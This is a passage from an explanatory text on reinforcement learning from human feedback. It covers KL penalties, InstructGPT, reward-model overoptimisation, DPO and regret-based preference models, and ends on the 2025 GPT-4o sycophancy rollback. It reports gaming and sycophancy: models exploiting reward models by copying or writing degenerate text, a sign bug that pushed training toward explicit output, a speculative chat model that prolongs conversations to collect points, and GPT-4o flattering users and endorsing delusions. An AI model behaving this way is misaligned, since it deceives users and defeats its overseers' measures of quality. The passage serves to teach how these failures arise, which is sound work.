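R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives this answer, and ρ(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

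Suppose a summary has 40 tokens, the reward model gives it a score of 2, and β is 0.05. If training has made every token 10% more probable, the logarithm is 40 × log 1.1, or 3.8, and the penalty is 0.19. If training has made every token ten times as probable, the logarithm is 92 and the penalty is 4.6, so the total reward is −2.6.

The average of this logarithm over the model's own answers is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL distance, between the two models. It is 0 when they give the same probabilities. Ziegler's team took the penalty from work by Natasha Jaques and her colleagues, who had applied it to chatbots.

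The KL penalty encourages the model to vary its answers instead of settling on one. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. In tasks where people judged only the style of a text, the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic. In one test that used a classifier of product reviews as the reward and had no penalty, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

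The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 1% of the time and a worse one 99% of the time, and their scores differ by 1.

| β | Probability of the good answer after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of 0, however high its score.

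### The summariser that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in the network. In two tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers hired through the company Scale AI saw four continuations at a time and picked the best, which spread the effort of reading the passage over more options. People preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices made no clear difference.

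An earlier version used ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers often applied the scale differently, and their scores drifted as they adjusted to the improving model.

The researchers then collected 60,000 choices for each of two summarisation tasks, one with news articles and one with posts from the discussion site Reddit. The labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles.

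But the model had mostly learned to copy. It took 71% of its sentences directly from the text when summarizing Reddit posts, and 98% when summarizing news articles. The labellers slightly preferred summaries that were just the first three sentences of the text.

Copying has the advantage of accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model per task and found that the copying model's were accurate for 26 posts and 29 articles. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries used its own words more often, but its summaries were accurate for only 8 posts and 19 articles. Its errors often came from swapping names or merging sentences wrongly. The instructions told labellers to penalise false statements and did not mention copying, so the model learned to copy because that was the easiest way to satisfy them.

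That does not explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to good summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked whether a summary was copied because this was a quick way to check its accuracy. On the Reddit task, two researchers chose the same one of four summaries 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. (These figures are from the paper's appendix; the main text gives 46% for researchers and labellers.) The reward model learned the labellers' standard rather than the researchers'.

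### A sign error overnight

In one training run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but because the penalty was reversed too, the model kept writing natural language while training pushed it toward the lowest possible rating.

The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The labellers could object only by giving low ratings, which the model was now being trained to get. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving every labeller a way to halt training, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to stop the assembly line.

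### Managing the labellers

Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries a year later, with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. Ziegler's team had collected labels continuously while the model trained, which made it hard to spot careless work in time. Stiennon's team instead sent labellers large batches and retrained the models between batches.

The researchers recruited people through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies and paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra for working fast. New labellers went through paid training and stayed only if they were quick enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The researchers also dismissed the lowest performers. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and sometimes video calls.

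For each comparison, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. They then recorded on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a set of comparisons that both groups judged, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In the training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels would have been more reliable, but the team usually preferred to spend the money on three different comparisons. Unlike Cobot's designers, the team also checked for drift by including the same kind of comparison in most batches, and found that the labellers' preferences stayed roughly constant.

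The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. 61% of the time, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those the Reddit users had written. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate those users, reached 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model reached about 70%, or about 65% after correcting for summary length. It also summarized news articles well, although it had never trained on any.

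These results are much more convincing than Ziegler's, because the researchers had checked that the labellers shared their standard and that the model was not simply copying. The comparison with imitation is less fair than it looks, because the feedback took thousands of hours of work and nobody spent the same time writing better summaries to imitate. The summaries that Reddit users quickly write at the end of a post are also not a high standard.

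The reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version about three times in four, but the reward model scored it higher only about two times in three.

### When the score stops meaning anything

To find out how far a reward model can be trusted, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with smaller and smaller KL penalties and asked people to compare the results with the original summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more, an effect called *overoptimisation*. Eventually, summaries with higher predicted scores were worse.

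The most heavily trained policy wrote strangely worded summaries. For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote that the "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", then added a stock complaint about the effects and a plea for help. Its summaries of quite different posts had the same structure and misspellings. They still conveyed roughly what each post was about, which may be why the reward model did not give them low scores.

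ROUGE, an older automatic score, had the same problem. Summaries chosen for their ROUGE score stopped improving sooner and never became as good as those chosen with the learned reward, so the learned reward was the better target.

### InstructGPT

In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors on the basis of a screening test and trained the models in three stages:

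1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked several of the models' answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model from the first stage practised on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, with the reward model scoring its answers.

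Most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's website. The researchers used at most 200 prompts from each user, so an enthusiast like Cobot's User M could not dominate the choice of tasks.

Labellers preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included such examples.

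GPT-3 was trained to continue web pages, and a web page that contains a question may well continue with another question. InstructGPT was trained to answer the question, as people wanted, though it had no more knowledge than the larger GPT-3. Much of GPT-3's shortfall apparently came from not attempting the task, which a fairly small amount of feedback could correct. The comparison is also biased towards InstructGPT, because most of the judges had helped train it. In a preliminary check, however, labellers who had provided no training data preferred it about as often.

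InstructGPT also benefited from training on the kinds of requests people really make. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues separately trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Against a common baseline, InstructGPT won 73% of the comparisons, while the model trained on FLAN won 30% and the one trained on T0 won 27%.

Other tests gave mixed results:

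| Test | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers to tricky questions | About twice as many |
| Made-up facts when the answer should rely on a given text | 21% instead of 41% |
| Toxic text when asked to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Gender and other social bias | No significant improvement |
| Reading comprehension, choosing a sensible continuation, French-to-English translation | Worse at first |

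The losses in the last row show that a model's other abilities can decline while people's approval of its answers rises. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the training on labellers' preferences, and the labellers liked the answers just as much. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a question's false premise or hedging at length when the answer was easy.

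### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues say their method aligns the model with "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than with human values in general. In Stiennon's project, the researchers' own judgment was the official standard, and they selected and trained labellers to match it. Twenty-one of that project's labellers answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and two-thirds were under 40.

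Close supervision makes labels more consistent but not more representative. If a company keeps only the labellers who agree with its researchers, a high agreement rate is partly a result of that selection. Stiennon and colleagues think this is acceptable for summaries, where people mostly agree on what is good. For more contested tasks, they recommend hiring labellers from the groups the model will affect.

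A single reward model combines everyone's choices, as Bradley did with his two pork tasters, and this causes a problem even when the labellers are perfectly representative. Suppose 70% of labellers always prefer a short answer and 30% always prefer a long one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a difference of 0.85 between the two scores, as if every labeller had a mild preference for short answers. If both answers are equally likely at the start and β is 0.05, ideal training multiplies the odds of the short answer by e^17, or more than 20 million. The minority would practically never get the answer it wanted. Cobot avoided this by using separate policies, but as a result it learned almost nothing about most users.

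### Weekly retraining

Most of the comparisons in InstructGPT showed answers from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. This risked the same problem that freezing the reward model had caused in Atari games. Continuing feedback also helped in Ziegler's summarisation tasks, where about two-thirds of the time labellers preferred the model trained with it to one whose labels were all collected at the start.

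In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic updated both the reward model and the policy about once a week with fresh feedback. Weekly updates let labellers judge the model's current behaviour without the constant retraining that had made quality control so difficult for Ziegler's team. Anthropic's models did better on almost all language tests after the training, whereas InstructGPT had initially lost ground, but the two projects differed in too many ways to attribute this difference to weekly retraining.

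Bai and colleagues also found that the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance. For small changes to a model, the KL distance grows with the square of the change, so its square root tracks the size of the change. Doubling the gain in reward therefore requires about four times the KL distance. But this reward is the learned reward model's score, which can keep rising after the answers have begun to get worse.

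### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

Plotting that decline precisely would require people to judge huge numbers of answers, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in their place. It had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from most of these labels. The researchers then trained policies on a proxy's scores and used the gold model to measure how good the policies' answers were.

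They also tried *best-of-n sampling*, which needs no further training of the policy. The model writes n answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL distance of this procedure is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for 8 answers and about 10 for 60,000.

If d is the square root of the KL distance, the gold score followed

d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

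The starting model scores 0. The number α describes the early gains and β the later decline. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) Both depend on the proxy. The paper shows their values only in charts, so the following example for reinforcement learning assumes α = 1 and β = 0.4:

| KL distance | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.8 |
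| 225 | 15 | −1.2 |

The best point to stop training is a KL distance of 20. At 225, the answers are worse than before training began, even though the proxy's score has kept rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. It is therefore unlikely that they had merely fitted a curve to their data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training and did not exploit the proxy any sooner, though the researchers tried only two policy sizes.

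At any given KL distance, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, which the researchers could also have achieved by stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, and they switched the penalty off in their other experiments.

### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues relate their curves to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Noise explains part of the effect. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus a random error that varies as much as the quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This noise makes the gains smaller than they seem, but it cannot make them negative.

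They attribute the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will then write answers longer than anyone wants to read.

The gold model's scores can also be wrong, as one of the paper's examples shows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. But the highest out of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, above that of the correct answer.

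The formulas therefore describe how a proxy diverges from another reward model, but do not cover that model's own divergence from human judgments. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention the robot that only appeared to grasp an object. They also expect their curves to no longer apply if a policy becomes capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

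Their formula could explain why regular retraining helps. If a policy covers the same total distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score rises by β × d × log k. In the example above, four stages would raise the best score from 1.8 to 4.3, because each stage ends before the decline sets in. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances can be added together.

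### What later work changed

The rise and fall also appears in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. A quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fits about equally well, so the general pattern is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

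The effect of the amount of data remains less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect, and states more accurate laws as a long-term goal.

Developers have since changed much of the InstructGPT method. Many skip the separate reward model, and others get their labels from AI systems or from users of a finished product instead of hired contractors. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so there is no need to predict how a labeller would judge it.

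## Direct preference optimisation and the regret model of preference

InstructGPT's developers trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers, then ran reinforcement learning against it while the language model wrote new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that the same comparisons can train the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

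### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the objective in the previous section: the score r(x, y) minus a penalty of β × log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] for moving away from the starting model ρ. In symbols, its best policy is

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer y. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why no other policy does better, rewrite the average penalised reward of a policy π as

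β × log Z(x) − β × (KL distance from π to π*).

The policy has no effect on the first term. The KL distance is 0 if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* gives the maximum.

Z(x) covers every text the model could write, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log [π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β × log Z(x).

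The first term measures how much more probable the best policy makes an answer than the starting model does. The second is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the second term cancels. For a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B, with π as the model in training, the difference is

D = β × log [π(A | x) / ρ(A | x)] − β × log [π(B | x) / ρ(B | x)],

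and the loss is −log [1 / (1 + e^−D)]. This is the usual loss for a reward model, except that the scores now come from the language model's own probabilities.

Suppose β is 0.5, and the starting model gives answer A 2% of the time and answer B 8% of the time. Before training, D is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training changes both probabilities to 4%, D is 0.5 × log 2 − 0.5 × log 0.5 = 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.41. The loss can also fall in less welcome ways:

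| Probability of A (chosen) | Probability of B (rejected) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 0.69 |
| 4% | 4% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.41 |
| 3% | 6% | 0.53 |

In the third row, the model has become less likely to give the answer people chose. In the last row, it still gives the rejected answer twice as often as the chosen one.

Each training step pushes A's probability up and B's down, with a strength of 1 / (1 + e^D). The strength is 0.95 for a pair that the model clearly misranks, with D at −3, and 0.05 for a pair with D at 3. When the researchers left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

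In theory, DPO can represent any preferences that a reward model could. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy, and DPO in effect picks the one for which Z(x) is 1.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the policy gradient algorithm used to train InstructGPT. In the first task, models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL distance, outperforming even a version of PPO that trained on the true reward.

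The second task used Stiennon's comparisons of Reddit summaries and a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's summaries beat the original ones in 36% of comparisons and PPO's did in 26%.

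GPT-4 seems to have been an adequate judge here. When comparing DPO with PPO, it agreed with people 67% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (65%). But it favoured long, repetitive summaries more than people did, so the researchers also asked it in their main prompt which summary was more concise.

The comparison with PPO was weak on the third task, which used Anthropic's dialogues. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but found no setting in which it beat the base model they had started DPO training from. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. These experiments show convincingly that DPO works on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but they are weaker evidence of how it compares with PPO that someone has spent months tuning.

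### When a separate reward model still helps

Later comparisons have been less favourable to DPO. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) states that DPO often does worse than conventional RLHF, citing three studies from 2024. One known weakness, shown in the third row of the table, is that the chosen answer can become less probable. To prevent this, some developers add an ordinary imitation loss on the chosen answers, and others add a penalty when the probability of those answers falls.

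*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports a comparison of PPO and DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, for which Rafailov's team had no working PPO model. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the other 28% were ties. The paper attributes such gaps to a mismatch between the answers in the dataset and those the model gives as it changes. DPO learns only from the dataset's fixed pairs, while PPO keeps producing new answers, which the reward model can score even though nobody has compared them.

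*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, is more cautious, noting that carefully tuned PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks. DPO's results also depend on the model it starts from. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), researchers trained models from the Qwen and Gemma families and compared them with each family's original instruction-following model. When DPO started from a model that had only learned to imitate good answers, it won 82% of comparisons for Qwen but only 54% for Gemma, excluding ties. When it started from the instruction-following model itself, it won 47% for both families, so it brought no measurable improvement.

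Theory gives some idea of when each method should win. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, first assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so that the only remaining problem is what each network can represent:

| | Reward model can represent people's true scores | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
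| Language model cannot | Separate reward model at least as good | Depends on the case |

InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy 175 billion, a disparity that might favour DPO if data were unlimited. Shi and colleagues construct a task with limited data in which DPO needs many more comparisons than reward modelling does. People's scores depend on only k of d features, and there are n comparisons. DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, whereas a reward model fitted to use few features can reduce its error to about k × log d / n. If 5 of 1,000 features matter and there are 10,000 comparisons, these expressions come to 0.1 and 0.0035. The example is artificial, but it shows that training a reward model first can reduce the amount of data needed, even though both methods use the same comparisons.

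Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, also prove that the two methods are equivalent only if the best policy under the penalised objective favours the answers people prefer, a condition developers can easily overlook. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, and the starting model gives B four times as often as A. With β at 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by 2.25, which still leaves B more probable. Yang and colleagues show that in such cases DPO can lower its loss while the model continues to favour the rejected answer, as in the last row of the earlier table.

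DPO is much simpler to run, and this evidence doesn't make it a poor choice for a small team with a good dataset. A separate reward model seems most useful when the language model moves far from the answers people compared. Developers can narrow the gap by collecting comparisons of the model's current answers and running DPO again, an approach similar to Anthropic's weekly retraining.

### Equal rewards, unequal prospects

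DPO changes how an algorithm uses comparisons but keeps the assumption, which most researchers have made since 2017, that a person comparing two clips prefers the one with the larger sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people base their preferences on something else. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, another member of the team, had earlier developed TAMER.

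Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal 5 steps away. In the first clip it takes 2 steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes 2 steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, although most people would surely pick the first.

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. (The word has a different meaning in dueling bandits, where it refers to the losses from trying inferior options.) If actions have no random results and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

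value of its first state − (sum of its rewards + value of its last state),

where the values assume that the robot behaves perfectly from then on. At the start, the value is −5. After 2 steps towards the goal it is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After 2 steps away it is −7, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting regret into the Bradley-Terry formula, with less regret counting as better, gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

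Regret is also the negative of the sum of the advantages of the clip's steps. COACH interprets feedback as an advantage measured against the agent's current policy. The advantages in regret are measured against the best policy, so a perfect step has an advantage of 0 and every other step has a negative one, however badly the agent usually behaves.

When luck plays a part, regret measures the quality of the decision rather than the result. Buying a lottery ticket that wins brings a high reward, but the choice still has some regret because it was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people can judge by the decision or the result, and that the wording of the question may influence which they choose.

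### What the comparisons can reveal

In theory, preferences based on regret can also identify the better action in cases where preferences based on reward cannot. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, and a risky one earns either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the prize is 9 instead of 11, the average falls to −0.5 and the safe action is better. Someone who always picks the clip with more reward ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so an algorithm cannot tell from these answers which action to take. Someone who judges by regret prefers both risky clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, and prefers the safe clip to both risky ones when it is 9.

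In tasks that can end, total reward also has the weakness of the 2017 reward models, because adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the preferences unchanged but may change the best behaviour. Preferences based on regret change when the best behaviour does. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always contain enough information to find the best policies, whereas comparisons based on total reward may not.

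The regret model assumes, however, that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Judges of Wilson's short Mountain Car clips needed the same foresight, which a beginner might lack. Regret is also harder to compute, because every change to the learned reward changes the best policy. Knox and colleagues estimated the values from a set of policies prepared in advance, which worked in small grids.

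### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online to judge the paths of a delivery van on a grid of 100 squares. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It lost 1 or 2 points with each move, depending on the road, and some squares had coins that added a point or roadblocks that subtracted one. Participants learned these rules by driving the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task or been inattentive, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

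| Prediction method | Average loss | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a probability. The regret model predicted people's choices better, although neither model predicted them well. Among pairs of paths with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the path that left the van in a better position. This supports the central claim more directly than the small difference in loss does.

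The researchers also used the preferences to learn reward functions. With small sets of comparisons, the regret model led to nearly perfect driving more often than the total-reward model. With larger sets, both models succeeded. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, and without that batch it led to worse driving than moving at random.

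The study covered one small game, and the participants knew its scoring rules, so they could work out roughly how good a position was. People judging an unfamiliar robot may have to rely more on what they see in the clip.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that if people judge by regret, a reward model learns something close to the optimal advantage. The model is trained to give steps scores whose totals explain people's choices, and when people judge by regret, the scores that do this are the advantages. In the example with the goal 5 steps away, the model would learn 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away, although the real reward is −1 for both.

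These scores are advantages, so the right way to use them is to take the action with the highest score, as TAMER does. But most RLHF algorithms for robots and games add up the scores as if they were rewards. With perfect scores, this leads to the same behaviour whatever the discount factor, because the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so no plan can earn more than 0. The agent also learns faster than it would from the real reward, because these scores are what Ng's ideal bonus would produce. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the total-reward assumption has worked so well despite describing people poorly.

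Real scores contain errors, and an error that adds the same amount to every step cannot be detected from comparisons. If all the scores are 1.5 too high, for example, a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. A greedy agent still heads for the goal, but an agent that adds up scores can earn 1 point per round trip by stepping away and back forever. This is the positive circuit that trapped Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents. If the scores are all too low, an agent that adds them up ends the run as soon as it can, even in a task such as pole balancing, where the aim is to keep going.

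The researchers compared both uses in 1,080 runs on small grids, using preferences that a program generated based on regret. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these they could predict which method did better from whether the best loop earned or lost points and whether the task was supposed to end. Adding clips that continued after the end of a run, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, brought the best score in each state closer to 0 but did not eliminate the error.

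This interpretation might also explain the "reward pits" in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games, since the judges favoured clips that looked promising, as people normally do under the regret model. Nobody has tested this explanation against the judges' answers, and their mistakes about what was promising may have mattered just as much.

### What this means for chat models

A chat model usually gives several answers in a conversation, but RLHF has typically scored each answer as if nothing came after it, which in effect sets the discount factor across turns to 0. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a good answer now can make the rest of the conversation worse.

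The problem disappears if the score is an advantage. Suppose someone asks for help with a broken printer, and one answer asks for the printer's model while another lists ten general tips. A labeller who considers the rest of the conversation may prefer the question. The score then already includes the later benefit, so choosing the best-scoring answer at each turn is also best for the whole conversation. Developers could keep their code unchanged and would only have to reinterpret what it does.

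It is unclear whether labellers judge answers this way, since the evidence about people comes from a delivery game. The distinction would matter in practice if developers began to add up scores over a whole conversation. The resulting chat model might prolong conversations to collect more points, or cut them short.

### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, combined the regret model with DPO's approach of training the policy directly. Knox was also on the team. They used a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. In that setting, the optimal advantage has a simple form:

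advantage of action a in state s = α × log π*(a | s),

where α determines how much variety counts. If people judge by regret, an algorithm can therefore replace each advantage in the preference formula with the logarithm of the policy's own probability for that action.

Suppose α and the discount factor are both 1. The policy gives the two actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and those in the other clip 0.5 and 0.2. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. The loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22, and training lowers it by making the actions in the preferred clip more probable relative to those in the other. No unwanted constant can be added to the scores, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. DPO is the special case in which each clip is a single action and both start from the same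 state.

The researchers tested the method on six tasks for a simulated robot arm. It beat a method with a separate reward model on five when both received the arm's exact position and had only one comparison for every two clips. When learning from images, the two methods did about equally well with the same sparse comparisons, but the one without a reward model trained 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the parameters. A program labelled the comparisons by regret, the basis for preferences that this method assumes.

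With 100 or 500 real human preferences per dataset, the results were mixed. Contrastive preference learning scored 109 against 89 for the method with a reward model on one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, but 48 against 72 on one from a walking robot. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking data did not fit the regret model because one person had labelled it using rules planned in advance.

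### Teaching people to fit the model

The labeller with the planned rules shows that people can change how they judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to get people to judge according to a chosen formula, instead of searching for one that already described them. They used the delivery game again and randomly assigned participants to a control group or to groups steered towards total reward or regret.

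| What the researchers changed | Shift towards total reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's total reward or regret | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate it | Significant | Significant |
| Taught it in the delivery game, then tested people in a space game | Significant | None |
| Changed only the question | Significant but small | Not significant |

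Displaying the numbers is impossible in practice, because a designer who could calculate them would not need anyone's preferences. Training people is more realistic, but calculating regret is tiring. People who learned to do it in one game and then had to learn a second game reported more trouble concentrating. The control group in the second game already judged by something close to regret, so there was also less room for improvement.

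The simplest change was to the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a further version, tunnels sent the van to random places, so a good decision could have a bad result. To get people to consider where the van ended up, the researchers asked which path they would "prefer to start with". This had no significant effect in the intended direction, but it moved people's answers significantly towards regret.

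Except in the display experiment, each group had only 9 or 10 people, so the small effects are uncertain. Better agreement with a formula also did not always produce a better reward function. People who learned to judge by total reward did so more consistently, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to information missing from such comparisons.

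Ibarz's Atari judges kept looking ahead despite instructions to judge only the visible outcome. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' results suggest that such an instruction has some effect, but that a designer should check people's answers before relying on the instruction.

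## GPT-4o in 2025: users' ratings as reward

ChatGPT users can rate an answer by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Unlike Hatgis-Kessell's participants, who answered a question that researchers had worded carefully, these users aren't asked anything specific. A rating may mean that the answer was correct, that it was kind, or that the conversation is over. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as a reward in training GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people.

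### The April update

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, and complaints came quickly. VentureBeat (2025) describes the model uncritically praising virtually any idea, and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complained that ChatGPT called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

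In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin", though he was struck that it existed at all. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

According to the second post, OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

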